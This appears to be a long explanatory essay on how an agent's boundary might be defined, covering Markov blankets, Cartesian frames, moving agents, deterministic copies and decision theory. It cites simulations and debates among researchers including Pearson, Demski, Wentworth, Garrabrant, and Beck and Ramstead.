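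The weaker definition also makes the boundary depend again on a researcher's choice of variables, and not only on the data. Sakthivadivel writes that "we only need blankets on the ones we wish to measure", meaning the variables that matter to the system's existence on some timescale. A researcher who leaves out a fast exchange of molecules may find a blanket where one who studies that exchange does not, and both could be right about their own variables.

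### A test on chemical spots

These arguments leave open what happens in a large system with only local interactions. In October 2026, Pearson tested one such system, the Gray–Scott model, in which a chemical, V, makes more of itself by consuming another chemical, U, which is continuously replenished. Under some conditions, V forms spots that grow, stretch, split in two, compete for U and disappear. The chemicals spread only by diffusion, so each point directly affects only its neighbours, and the spots should have Markov blankets if short-range forces guarantee them.

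Pearson simulated the chemicals on a square grid with 1,024 points on each side, where a typical spot had a radius of about 21 points. A program outlined each spot from its concentration of V. He took the average concentration of V in a spot's core as the inside and the average in a ring 24 points wide around it as the outside. His proposed blanket was the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the spot's edge. From 500 snapshots of one long run he obtained 96,315 instances, counting a spot again each time it appeared in a snapshot. He then estimated how much information the inside and outside shared:

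| What is known | Shared information (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

Knowing the flux increased the dependence between inside and outside by 73%. Pearson attributes this to flux being a collider, which is a common effect of two variables. How much of a chemical diffuses across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations inside and outside. If we know that the inside exceeds the outside by 2, learning that the inside is 5 tells us that the outside is 3, even if the two were previously unrelated.

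To check this, he instead used the concentrations at the edge, which describe the state of the boundary. The dependence fell, as his explanation predicts, but only by about a fifth. A purely linear test would have been misleading, because by that measure the flux removed about 38% of the shared variance. The failure persisted when he outlined the spots by another method, and neither crowding nor the spots' age or size explained it.

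A thicker boundary made the spot's core nearly independent of the outside, given the boundary. Pearson measured the dependence between the core and a ring just beyond a band of the surrounding field. Given the flux alone, the dependence was 0.173 nats, higher than before because he measured the outside slightly differently. Conditioning on the band as well reduced it to 0.092 nats when the band was 8 points wide and 0.032 when it was 16. For bands at least 24 points wide, about one spot radius, it was at most 0.005.

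He attributes this to short-range coupling. Any influence has to diffuse through the whole band, and the dependence is concentrated within about one radius of the edge. It probably also helps that a band contains chemicals that left the spot at different times, so its present state preserves some of the history that a thin edge loses. The wall in the earlier example preserved no such history.

But Pearson repeated the test on disks of the same size placed where there was no spot, and a band of only 16 points screened those too. Local interactions did produce blankets, as Friston argued, but they produced them around empty regions as readily as around spots. Anyone searching this field for blankets would need some other way to tell which ones enclose a spot.

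The test covers one setting of one model at single moments, and the model lacks the random fluctuations that Friston's theory assumes. The test also uses two averages in place of the full inside and outside. This could hide a dependence but not create one, provided that the outlines of the spots do not depend on those averages. Pearson considers that assumption reasonable but did not verify it. The results therefore rule out the thin boundaries he tried but do not rule out others.

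Identifying a boundary can involve both choice and discovery. Pearson had to specify an inside, an outside and a boundary himself before the simulation could prove him wrong, which it did. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm automates much of this labelling, but somebody still has to decide what to measure.

### When blankets are too easy to find

Critics also object that blankets are too easy to find. *The Markov Blanket Trick* (Raja, Valluri and colleagues, 2021) argues that the free energy principle is just a way to extend Bayesian inference to every domain using Markov blankets, and that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. On this view, describing a system as an agent that infers its surroundings tells us little about the system, because the method would describe almost anything the same way.

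Pearson calculated a variational free energy for his spots, and it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as he had hoped. But a simple measure of how far a spot's profile differed from the average followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. He could have calculated the free energy whether or not the spots inferred anything, and the model's equations contain no inference. Pearson also kept flux as his main proposed blanket after it failed. Switching to whichever variable gave the best result would have been the kind of after-the-fact fitting that Raja and colleagues criticize.

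In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), Maxwell Ramstead replies that Raja and colleagues' argument is valid but has a flawed premise, and that newer work on the principle answers the issues they raise. Some of that work does answer the charge that blankets are stipulated without argument, because it tries to derive them from how a system's parts interact. But the more it succeeds, the stronger the other half of the objection becomes, because if nearly every large system has a weak blanket, then having one, like having a causal blanket, is little evidence that something is an agent.

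Stones are the usual example. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) uses the term "pebble challenge" for the problem that the mathematics seems to apply to a pebble as well as to an organism. Friston and Stephan had already responded to this problem in 2007, arguing that a plant is out of equilibrium and exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, whereas a stone is largely at equilibrium. That difference is real, but it makes blankets look worse as a test of agency. At equilibrium, missing links are more likely to produce a blanket, so a stone may have a better blanket than a plant.

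The label "internal" can also end up on the wrong thing. Van Es and Kirchhoff describe an egg-and-spoon race with the egg as the internal states, the spoon as the sensory states and the runner as the external states. Like a living thing, the egg stays within the range of conditions in which it remains whole. But the runner does the balancing, and this description treats the runner as the egg's environment.

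### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues accept that an agent's boundary is chosen and argue that the other parts of agency are too. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that nobody can decide whether a system meets any of these four requirements without first making a further commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. In their scheme, a Markov blanket is part of the frame and can't replace it.

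Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes, and plausible choices can differ in whether the model contains an agent. Goals are even less constrained. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can count as having that temperature as its goal, and a rock can count as having the goal of rolling downhill. Excluding such cases requires a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on the definition chosen. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

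Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof for later. They make a good case that no measurement can identify an agent until someone decides what counts as one. This also applies to blankets, because even an exact blanket would settle only the first of their four requirements.

Abel and colleagues make a stronger claim when they call the commitments arbitrary. Several choices can be possible without being equally good. In physics, velocity is relative to a frame of reference, but exact rules convert a velocity from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet. Cartesian frames have part of what is needed, since morphisms relate one agent's options to another's, but Garrabrant's theory does not rank the frames.

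### What could make one boundary better than another

Abel and colleagues suggest choosing the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that some systems are best understood as agents with beliefs and desires. Critch's infiltration could provide part of a score, since it measures how much worse we predict the inside when we ignore the outside. On its own, though, it would favour useless boundaries, such as one around the whole world, which has no infiltration because nothing is outside it. A sensible score would also have to reward a boundary for making the system's behaviour easier to explain in terms of options and goals than in terms of physics. A pebble would do badly on that part, because attributing goals to it adds nothing to a physical account of how it rolls.

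Probabilities can also help to choose between two frames on the same worlds. In the umbrella example, the agent in one frame chooses whether to take the umbrella, and the agent in the other chooses whether to match the weather or go against it. The person described earlier has the umbrella on 80% of days regardless of the weather, so the agent's choices are independent of the weather in the first frame but not in the second. The second frame can't explain this dependence because its agent has no way to observe the weather, so the first frame describes this person better.

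The result is reversed for someone who looks outside and correctly matches their umbrella choice to the weather on 80% of both rainy and sunny days. Whether they have the umbrella depends on the weather, but whether they match it does not. The test therefore seems to identify what a person is deciding.

The test doesn't always give an answer. If the person tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, the choices are independent of the weather in both frames, however often it rains. The test can also give the wrong answer when a shared cause, such as the season, influences both the weather and the person's habits. In such cases one would have to intervene, for example by persuading the person to take the umbrella more often and checking which frame still passes.

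Biologists may prefer a criterion that doesn't depend on the observer's predictions. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a description in terms of free energy can't by itself show which systems produce their own boundaries, since pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have steady states that one can describe with probabilities. They propose asking whether a system regenerates the structures it depends on to keep existing. A cell does this when it rebuilds its membrane, unlike a pebble, which doesn't rebuild its surface. Van Es and Kirchhoff likewise add autonomy to the Markov blanket as a criterion, by which they mean roughly that a system's processes sustain one another and would stop without that support.

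This criterion has the advantage that a biologist can test it experimentally, for instance by blocking a membrane's repair and seeing what happens to the cell. But it is narrower than what Garrabrant wants, since an algorithm doesn't build the machine it runs on.

Finally, the best boundary can depend on what one wants to know. Someone studying how a blind person crosses a road has good reason to count the cane as part of the person, as in Bohr's example of the stick, while someone designing a better cane has good reason to treat it as a separate object. These choices aren't arbitrary, and both people can accept each other's findings.

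## Agents that move and interfaces that change

A blind person moves around, and their cane is part of their boundary, if at all, only while they are using it. A definition that ties the boundary to fixed places or fixed parts can't account for either change. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) published an argument by Sam Eisenstat, another AI safety researcher, that Markov blankets fail for this reason. Demski later withdrew the general claim, but the discussion under his post clarified what a moving blanket requires.

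### An agent in a corridor

Eisenstat's argument is about structural blankets, which consist of fixed nodes in a causal graph. Each node could describe a small region of space at one moment, with arrows to the same region and its neighbours a moment later. One can draw such a graph without first identifying any agents.

Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor divided into numbered cells. Each cell contains a fair coin, which is flipped again before every step. The agent steps left if the coin in its own cell shows heads and right if it shows tails. After T steps it could be up to T cells from its start in either direction, so the shortest unbroken stretch certain to contain it is 2T + 1 cells long. After ten steps, that stretch is 21 cells long, and the agent occupies one of them.

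Leaving out the cells in the stretch that the agent can't occupy at a given moment helps only a little. After ten steps the agent must be in an even-numbered cell, which still leaves 11 possibilities. Counting each cell at each moment as a separate node, there are 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 nodes where the agent might be between the start and the tenth step. In any one run it occupies 11 of them, and the other 55 are empty corridor. A set that never includes empty corridor can contain only the starting node. The 66 nodes have a Markov blanket, but no fixed set of nodes contains all of the agent and nothing else in every run.

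A Markov blanket is a property of the probability model before anyone learns the values of particular variables. Demski therefore calls it a mathematical error to reply that the right blanket exists but we don't know where to draw it until we see which way the agent goes. If we knew every value, no variable would carry new information about another, so any set of nodes would count as a blanket.

The argument doesn't apply to things that stay still or move predictably. If every coin were certain to show heads, the agent would move one cell left at each step, and the 11 nodes along its path would contain it exactly. A falling stone can therefore have a structural blanket of its own, unlike an animal that might dodge the stone.

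A modeller could avoid the problem by giving the agent a single node at each moment, wherever the agent is. Demski objects that the modeller would already need to have identified the agent to do this, and that the blanket would be drawn around a node that amounts to the label "you".

### A blanket that travels with the agent

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, not just a set of nodes. It can even be a variable calculated from the whole state of the world. Demski accepted this and marked his post as no longer endorsed.

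In the corridor, such a variable is "the coin in the agent's cell", which we calculate by looking up where the agent is and reading the coin there. After ten steps, the coin in cell 0 has only about 0.044 bits of mutual information with the agent's next step, because the agent is in that cell about a quarter of the time. The coin in the agent's cell has a full bit, and once we know it, no other coin helps us predict that step.

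Wentworth then objected to his own reply. If we don't know where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which variable, or which function of the variables, is its blanket. He still thought that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but he conceded that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is.

Demski now defended the blanket. He suggested variables such as the temperature and lighting at the surface of the skin. Someone could know that these form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. The corridor example supports this, since the coin in the agent's cell is equally likely to show heads wherever the agent is, so seeing heads reveals nothing about the agent's position. But defining "the coin in the agent's cell" as a variable still requires a rule that locates the agent in every possible state of the corridor. We can stipulate such a rule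 for a toy example, but for a world of particles, it would be most of what we wanted from a definition of the boundary.

Demski also worried, after a later conversation with Eisenstat, that a blanket not derived from a causal graph may lack the causal properties that let us speak of inputs and outputs. For example, we can change the coin in the agent's cell from heads to tails by turning it over or by moving the agent to a nearby cell where the coin already shows tails. The agent steps right in both cases but ends up in different places. So if we care about where it ends up, changing the input has no single effect.

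Another participant proposed building a simpler causal model on top of the detailed one, with a rule for translating both states and interventions between the two. A model containing only the agent's coin and its next step would meet this requirement, since both ways of changing the coin have the same effect on the step, but it would fail if it also included the agent's final position.

Demski had been thinking mainly of Critch's directed blanket, but that definition already lets the boundary depend on the state of the world. Suppose the agent in the corridor has no memory, and its active state is its latest step. If we take the coin in cell 0 as the sensory state and treat everything else as external, infiltration after ten steps is about 0.96 bits, almost all of the one bit that specifies the next step. We can also describe the corridor from the agent's position, by listing the coin here,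 the coins one cell to the left and right, and so on, along with the number of the agent's cell. This list contains the same information, but with "the coin here" as the sensory state, infiltration is zero.

Critch's requirement that the state split one-to-one also removes the ambiguity about inputs, because it makes the agent's position part of the external state. Changing "the coin here" while holding everything else fixed can then only mean turning the coin over. Critch's definition therefore keeps the inputs and outputs that Wentworth's more general definition may lose, but it requires dividing up the entire world.

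His definition doesn't supply the function that finds the agent. Infiltration can help compare candidates only if the world is varied enough. If every coin always shows heads, the next step is certain, and infiltration is zero for the fixed cell too. One critic of Critch's measures made a similar point about a pattern gliding through an otherwise empty simulation, where many arbitrary boundaries would score well. To single out the pattern's own boundary, the simulation would have to include things for the pattern to react to.

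Letting a boundary move also does not guarantee that it will screen anything off. The flux Pearson measured followed each chemical spot from snapshot to snapshot but failed as a Markov blanket.

### Labels that change from moment to moment

Beck and Ramstead designed their algorithm for this kind of case. Critics had objected that a flame can't have a Markov blanket because its material keeps changing. They reply that a blanket can follow a condition instead of a piece of matter. For a flame travelling along a fuse, the blanket could be wherever the temperature reaches the ignition point.

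They consider a fixed blanket both too strict, because it excludes the flame, and too lax, because it lets any segment of the fuse count as an object. Allowing blankets to move solves the first problem but worsens the second, because it allows far more candidates. Beck conceded in a comment on Demski's post that blankets alone don't define objects, since every node has one. The algorithm therefore needs another criterion, so it looks for the labels that give the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

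The model behind it has two levels. At the lower level are measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature at each point on a fuse. At the upper level are a few summary variables for the outside (η), the boundary (b) and the inside (μ). Each element has a label at each moment, and the label determines which summary variables its measurement depends on. If y is the measurement of an element currently labelled "inside", then

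$$p(y \mid \text{inside}, \eta, b, \mu) = p(y \mid \text{inside}, \mu)$$

Two rules make this a blanket. The summary variables for inside and outside can't affect each other directly, and no element can change from "outside" to "inside" without being "boundary" in between. In the corridor, one could label the agent's cell inside and the cells on either side boundary. When the agent steps right, the cell it leaves becomes boundary and the cell it enters becomes inside. The next cell along changes from outside to boundary, and the cell behind the agent's old position becomes outside. Every change obeys the second rule, even though the agent has moved.

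The algorithm has to infer both the labels and the summary variables, so it estimates the labels from its current guess about the summary variables, then the summary variables from the labels. It repeats this before adjusting the equations that connect them. Beck and Ramstead trained it at least ten times on each system, with 50 rounds each time, and kept the run that scored highest on a measure that rewards fitting the data and penalizes complexity.

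In a simulated Newton's cradle, five balls hang in a row, and up to three of them start pulled aside. An older method that looks for a fixed blanket finds one object centred on the middle ball, regardless of how the balls move. The new algorithm most often labels the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. The boundary consists of balls that briefly pick up speed in a collision, so most of the time it contains no balls. In the next most common solution, the still balls are the boundary, the balls swinging on one side are the object, and those swinging on the other side are the environment.

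Beck and Ramstead ran their algorithm on 200 simulated flames burning along a fuse, measured at 200 places and 800 moments. The algorithm labels the burning zone as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and both the burned and unburned fuse as the environment. When one flame goes out, its label disappears. The summary variable for the inside tracks heat release, while the one for the outside tracks the flame's position. The agent-centred description of the corridor also put position on the outside. Some runs gave less sensible results, such as labelling the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these had lower scores.

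The Lorenz system has only one element, a point moving chaotically between two loops. The algorithm labels it "object" near one loop, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. These labels separate periods of time rather than parts of a system. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading the result as one object that changes its identity as it moves between the loops.

Particles in an artificial-life program called Particle Lenia form a simulated cell with a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grows rotating tails. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels as they moved.

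Most of the numbers in these experiments describe the set-up, but a few describe what the algorithm learned, such as the five objects in the cell and the roughly six dimensions of the fuse's behaviour. The only evidence that the labels are right is that the coloured plots match what a person would expect to see. Beck and Ramstead report no accuracy scores, and although they call some solutions the most common, they don't give the proportion of runs that produced them. They could have scored at least the labels for the fuse, because the simulation records where the fuel is burning.

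The experiments answer part of Demski's original complaint. The elements in the boundary can differ from one run to the next, and nobody has to tell the algorithm where the flame is. It learns from data the kind of high-level variable that Demski thought a modeller would have to supply. Beck and Ramstead also claim to have settled the debate about whether such objects fit the framework. But the algorithm assumes a blanket among its summary variables and searches for labels to match, so a sensible set of labels doesn't show that the original elements are independent given their boundary. The Lorenz result suggests that the algorithm can apply the labels quite freely.

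The algorithm also can't yet predict where a boundary will go. Beck and Ramstead's general model lets the state of the boundary influence how labels change, but they dropped this influence from the version they ran to keep the calculation manageable. Without new data, that version soon treats all three labels as equally likely for each element, so a long-range forecast for a corridor of 21 cells would expect seven to be inside the agent. It also treats the summary variables as changing linearly and any departure from this as noise.

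### The corridor as a Cartesian frame

The agent's choice at a single step makes a small table:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Always step left** | heads, left | tails, left |
| **Always step right** | heads, right | tails, right |
| **Left on heads, right on tails** | heads, left | tails, right |
| **Right on heads, left on tails** | heads, right | tails, left |

This table is the same as the umbrella table for a person who can see the weather, except for the words in it. It doesn't include the corridor's cells. After ten steps the agent could be in any of 11 cells, but the table for its next choice has the same four rows and two columns in all of them. Eisenstat's argument doesn't apply, because the table contains no regions of space to include or leave out.

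Longer walks need larger tables. With two steps there are 64 policies, since the second step can depend on both coins the agent has seen, and with three there are 16,384. The growth comes from what the agent can remember, so it would be the same for an agent that pressed buttons without moving.

The frame avoids the problem of movement by leaving out where the agent is. Suppose the thing in the corridor is a robot, and a person in another building steers it while watching the coins through a camera. The table is the same as it would be if the robot decided for itself. It shows that something can make the robot's step depend on the coin, but not whether that something is in the corridor. Adding the robot's position to the description of each world would give the agent control over that position, but still wouldn't identify the robot as the agent. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explicitly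 does not assume that an agent is an object that persists over time.

### Time as a series of partitions

Garrabrant has a way to represent an agent that acts repeatedly. If each possible world is a complete history, then each moment defines a partition of the histories, in which two histories are in the same part if they agree up to that moment. At the start, all the histories are in one part. Each later partition divides the parts of the previous one, until every history is in its own part.

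His example is a three-digit binary number, which has eight possible values. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe sees it and chooses the second, and Yosef sees that and chooses the third. At the start Yosef has eight policies, because he has two choices for the first digit and four ways to make the third depend on the second. Zoe can choose 0, choose 1, copy the first digit or reverse it, which gives four columns.

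Yosef can't observe the second digit in this frame, even though he sees it before his last move. To observe it in Garrabrant's sense, he would have to be able to make any of his choices depend on it, including the first digit, which he chooses before he sees the second. The second digit also varies within the column where Zoe copies, and an observable property can't vary within a column.

To represent Yosef after his first move, Garrabrant assigns the first digit to the environment. The environment's four options are now the four possible values of the first two digits, and Yosef has 16 policies, one for each way of making the third digit depend on them. He gains policies even though he loses a choice, because each policy must now cover both values of the first digit. Before, when he chose that digit himself, he would never have used a plan for the value he didn't choose.

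Eight worlds have 256 properties, which is few enough to count how many Yosef controls and observes:

| | Before the first digit | After the first digit |
|---|---|---|
| **Yosef's policies** | 8 | 16 |
| **Environment options** | 4 | 4 |
| **Controllable properties** | 162 | 16 |
| **Observable properties** | 2 | 16 |

At the start, Yosef can observe only the two trivial properties. Afterwards, he can observe anything that depends only on the first two digits. He can no longer control the first digit, but he can still control the third, or whether the third matches the second.

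Garrabrant proved that, in general, an agent never gains a controllable property or loses an observable one as the partitions become finer. The later agent's environment includes the earlier choices, so anything the later agent can guarantee must hold however those choices turned out, which means the earlier agent could have guaranteed it too. An observable property remains observable because the later agent can take the earlier agent's policies for conditioning on it and apply them separately to each possible past.

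Each frame in the series represents the agent from some moment onwards, not just at that moment. Garrabrant thinks this is more natural, though he also shows how to separate out the choice the agent makes between one moment and the next. He calls this treatment of time his current favourite but says he is uncertain about it.

### New tools and replaced parts

Tools seem to contradict the theorem, because people can do more after picking one up. Suppose someone needs a long stick to knock an apple off a branch, and a passer-by may or may not lend them one. They can leave the apple where it is but can't guarantee getting it down, so whether it comes down is not controllable. Once they are holding the stick, it appears to be controllable.

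In Garrabrant's series of frames, the person gains no control even then. The later frames still have a column in which the passer-by refused, and no policy brings the apple down in that column. Representing the gain requires deleting the column, as with the meteor in the umbrella example. This corresponds to another view of time that Garrabrant describes, in which events rule out possible worlds. He prefers to keep all the worlds and distinguish them more finely. If the person could have fetched a stick without help, they would have no control to gain, because "fetch the stick and use it" would have been among the policies from the start.

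Frames can describe what a new tool makes possible, but they show the person's new reach only as a change in which outcomes the person can bring about. Nothing in the table marks the tip of the stick as the agent's new edge. The labelling algorithm could relabel the stick's particles as boundary when the person picks it up, but it may treat a boundary that starts to behave differently as a new object, as it did with the simulated cell's membrane once the cell had grown tails.

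Organisms raise the problem even without tools, because they continually replace their parts. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on (2022)*, a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, argues that living systems differ from machines in constantly destroying and rebuilding their boundaries. It concludes that stable Markov blankets are not a feature of organisms, or of any model that captures what organisms need to exist. Beck and Ramstead can answer the point about stability, since their labels can pass from one molecule to another, which lets their model follow a membrane while its molecules change. They have less to say about the rebuilding, because the model doesn't represent that the cell makes the membrane and would die without it.

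*A Matter of Time* draws the stronger conclusion that a blanket is meaningful only after one identifies the living system by other means, such as its self-maintenance. On this view, the blanket can change any number of times, because the cell's identity over time doesn't depend on it.

A Cartesian frame doesn't include an agent's molecules, so it stays the same when they are replaced. It also stays the same when the whole agent is replaced. Suppose Yosef chooses the first digit and then leaves, and a friend who has seen the second digit but not the first chooses the third. Treated as one agent, the two of them have the same eight policies as Yosef had alone, and the table is identical. The frame therefore doesn't show whether the same agent was present throughout.

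*Individuality from information and intervention (2026)* takes up that question for patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. These patterns have no membranes and can divide or merge. The paper combines interventions with algorithmic information, which measures a pattern by the length of the shortest program that produces it. It links two regions of space-time at level k if a chain of steps joins them and no single step exceeds k. Because the limit applies to each step and not to the total, a long series of small changes can connect an early form to a late one that hardly resembles it. A higher k allows more abrupt changes and so groups more regions together. The definition gives a nested series of answers about which stages belong to the same individual, and researchers still have to choose the level that suits their question.

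Demski said that no existing framework he knew of, including Cartesian frames, factored sets and active inference, solved the problem of following an agent through space. This view appeared in a summary that another writer prepared with his comments and removed after Demski changed his mind about Markov blankets. But Wentworth's reply had concerned only blankets and gave no reason to think better of frames. Demski also said he saw no fundamental reason the right mathematics couldn't exist.

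## Deterministic dependencies, copies and predictors

Suppose the weather reading is always correct and the person always follows it. Then only two worlds have nonzero probability. Either it rains, the reading indicates rain and the person takes the umbrella (probability 0.3), or it is sunny, the reading indicates sun and the person leaves the umbrella at home (probability 0.7).

The weather, the reading and the umbrella have become copies of one another. Any two of them share about 0.88 bits, which is all the information either contains. So the reading still screens the umbrella off from the weather, but now any one of the three screens off the other two from each other. Someone with only a record of these mornings couldn't tell which of the three is the interface. In the original example, the reading and the umbrella shared about 0.105 bits given the weather, so the weather was not a blanket.

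### Why there can be several smallest blankets

A rule called the intersection property guarantees that a variable has only one smallest blanket, a result that *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) traces to Pearl's work in 1988. For three variables, Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, states the rule as

$$A \perp X \mid Y \ \text{ and }\ A \perp Y \mid X \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A \perp (X, Y)$$

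where ⊥ means "is independent of". If X adds nothing about A once we know Y, and Y adds nothing once we know X, then the two together are uninformative about A. Let A be the umbrella, X the weather and Y the reading. In the deterministic example both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

The rule holds whenever the distribution is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. The premises make P(a | x) equal to P(a | y) for every x and y that can occur together. If the reading sometimes indicates sun in the rain, the chance of an umbrella given rain equals the chance given a reading of sun, which equals the chance given sunny weather, so the weather is uninformative about the umbrella. A perfect reading never indicates sun in the rain, so these equalities no longer link rain to sunny weather, and the chances can differ. Boege points out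 that the rule also holds under a weaker condition, which is that such chains of equalities connect all the values of X and Y.

Only one of the two steps from weather to umbrella has to be perfect for the problem to arise:

| | Smallest blankets of the umbrella | Smallest blankets of the weather |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading right 9 times in 10, followed 8 times in 10** | reading | reading |
| **Reading always right, followed 8 times in 10** | reading; weather | reading |
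| **Reading right 9 times in 10, always followed** | reading | reading; umbrella |
| **Reading always right, always followed** | reading; weather | reading; umbrella |

*Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) gives a test for such cases. The smallest blanket is unique exactly when the variables that belong to every smallest blanket form a blanket themselves. In the table's last row, the umbrella's two blankets share no variables, so this set is empty and doesn't screen off anything.

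*Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) describes data with several smallest blankets as common in practice. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) finds that the intersection property rarely holds for embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words.

Certainty causes a different problem. If it is sure to rain, all three variables are constant, so any set of variables is a blanket. The same would be true of the corridor if we knew the value of every node, and it is true of any deterministic world whose starting state we know exactly.

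### Noise, starting conditions and experiments

A little noise makes the smallest blanket unique again. If the reading is wrong on 1 morning in 100 and the person departs from it equally often, the umbrella's smallest blanket is the reading alone. But the data provide little evidence for choosing the reading over the weather, because only mornings when the two disagree can show which one the person follows. Given the weather, the reading and the umbrella share about 0.06 bits of information at these rates, and about 0.009 bits if both rates are 1 in 1,000.

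The noise also has to exist in the real system, because a modeller who only assumes it can get either answer by choosing where to add it. Adding errors between the weather and the reading, and between the reading and the umbrella, makes the reading separate the other two variables, whereas letting the reading and the umbrella depart from the weather independently makes the weather separate them.

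In a world with deterministic laws, uncertainty about the starting conditions can play the same role as noise. Critch's formalism allows this because it starts with a probability distribution over states of the world. But if only the weather is uncertain, the three variables are still copies of one another. We must also be uncertain about something that can make the reading differ from the weather, such as a flat battery that makes the instrument always indicate sun. If we list the battery as a variable, the ambiguity returns, because the weather and the battery together determine the reading. The umbrella then has two smallest blankets again: the reading alone, and the weather with the battery.

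According to a theorem that Boege describes, if X and Y each screen A off from the other, then their common part screens A off from both. The common part is the most detailed quantity that one can calculate from X alone and also from Y alone. In the battery example, it is the reading. With perfect copies, it is whether the morning is rainy, which one can tell from either the sky or the instrument. The theorem therefore identifies one boundary as a piece of information, but doesn't locate it in the sky or the instrument.

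An experiment can locate it. Set the instrument to "rain" by hand on a sunny morning, and the person takes the umbrella while the sky stays clear. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, define an intervention in this way, following Pearl. It replaces the probabilities for one variable, which affects whatever is causally downstream and nothing upstream. Writing "do" for an intervention,

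$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{reading} = \text{rain}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{reading} = \text{rain})) = 0.3$$

This is the best of the repairs because it works even when the system has no noise. But it requires either the experiment or a causal graph we already have reason to trust, and the record of mornings provides neither.

### Particles without random fluctuations

Friston's theory has to deal with near-determinism because he expects it in living things. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues call things "precise particles" if their own states have little or no random fluctuation, and give "you and me" as examples. But very small particles fluctuate a great deal.

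In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues work out what happens to the blanket when these fluctuations vanish. The equations for internal and active states then have no random terms, so the starting values of those states and the whole path of the sensory states determine their paths. Since the active path adds no further information, the sensory path alone is a path blanket. The person who always follows a fallible reading is a simple example, since the reading determines what the person does.

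The external states still fluctuate, so the world as a whole isn't deterministic, and Friston and colleagues can treat noise in the sensory states as the effect of fast external states. Their result also means that active states drop out of the smallest blanket. Under the equations, active states still count as part of the boundary because they carry influence outward, but they are no longer needed for screening off.

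### Options that an agent never takes

A Cartesian frame contains no probabilities, so it does not require noise. If the reading is always correct, the person can observe the rain as well as the reading, because any option that depends on the reading also depends on the rain. The frame has the same four rows as before, even if the person always chooses "take it only if it rains".

Someone who thinks that only the person's actual policy was ever possible would delete the other three rows:

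| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take it only if it rains** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

Nothing is now controllable, because control requires at least two rows. But all sixteen properties are observable, because an agent with only one option automatically follows every conditional policy. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes a one-row frame as the point of view of a powerless bystander. If the weather is fixed too, only one cell remains, and every way of dividing the world between agent and environment gives the same table.

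If a Cartesian frame gives a deterministic agent several rows, we need a reason to include the ones it never uses. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept that a deterministic agent can truly take only one action. They regard the alternatives as hypotheticals that the agent constructs to compare them, and liken these to notes on scratch paper. This is a good reason to include several rows in an agent's own model of its situation. It is less helpful to a biologist deciding which options to attribute to a cell, because the cell may not construct any hypotheticals.

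Noise in real agents makes their other options possible, but what happens when an agent takes an option by accident is a poor guide to what would happen if she chose it. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which an agent can take $1 or $100, but very occasionally a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. If she nearly always takes the $1, then whenever she takes the $100 a cosmic ray is probably responsible, and she ends up $900 worse off. An agent who judges actions by what they are evidence for will therefore keep taking the $1.

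### An exact copy

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an agent and her twin, who reason in exactly the same way and must each cooperate or defect in separate rooms. The obvious frame treats the twin as the environment. Here each cell gives the agent's payoff:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Defecting pays $1,000 more in each column. But because the twins always choose alike, they can only both cooperate or both defect. A Cartesian frame has to assign a possible world to every pair of options, and two of these pairs have none. One could keep the table by adding two worlds that can't happen. Causal decision theorists, who evaluate an act only by what it causes, effectively reason this way. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many decision theorists consider it rational to defect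 against a perfect copy, but argues that they are mistaken.

We could instead count the twin as part of the agent. The table then has two rows and one column, with $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting, so cooperating is better. We could also leave the twin in the environment and label the single column "the twin does the same", since an environment option can depend on what the agent does, as Zoe's did when she copied Yosef's digit. The table is identical either way, so we can't tell from it whether the twin is part of the agent or only makes the same choice she does.

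In Garrabrant's thick frames, the twins' shared decision could instead be the boundary state. The inside and the outside must agree on this state, which excludes the impossible pairs. But the boundary then contains the agent's whole decision, so the inside has nothing left to choose.

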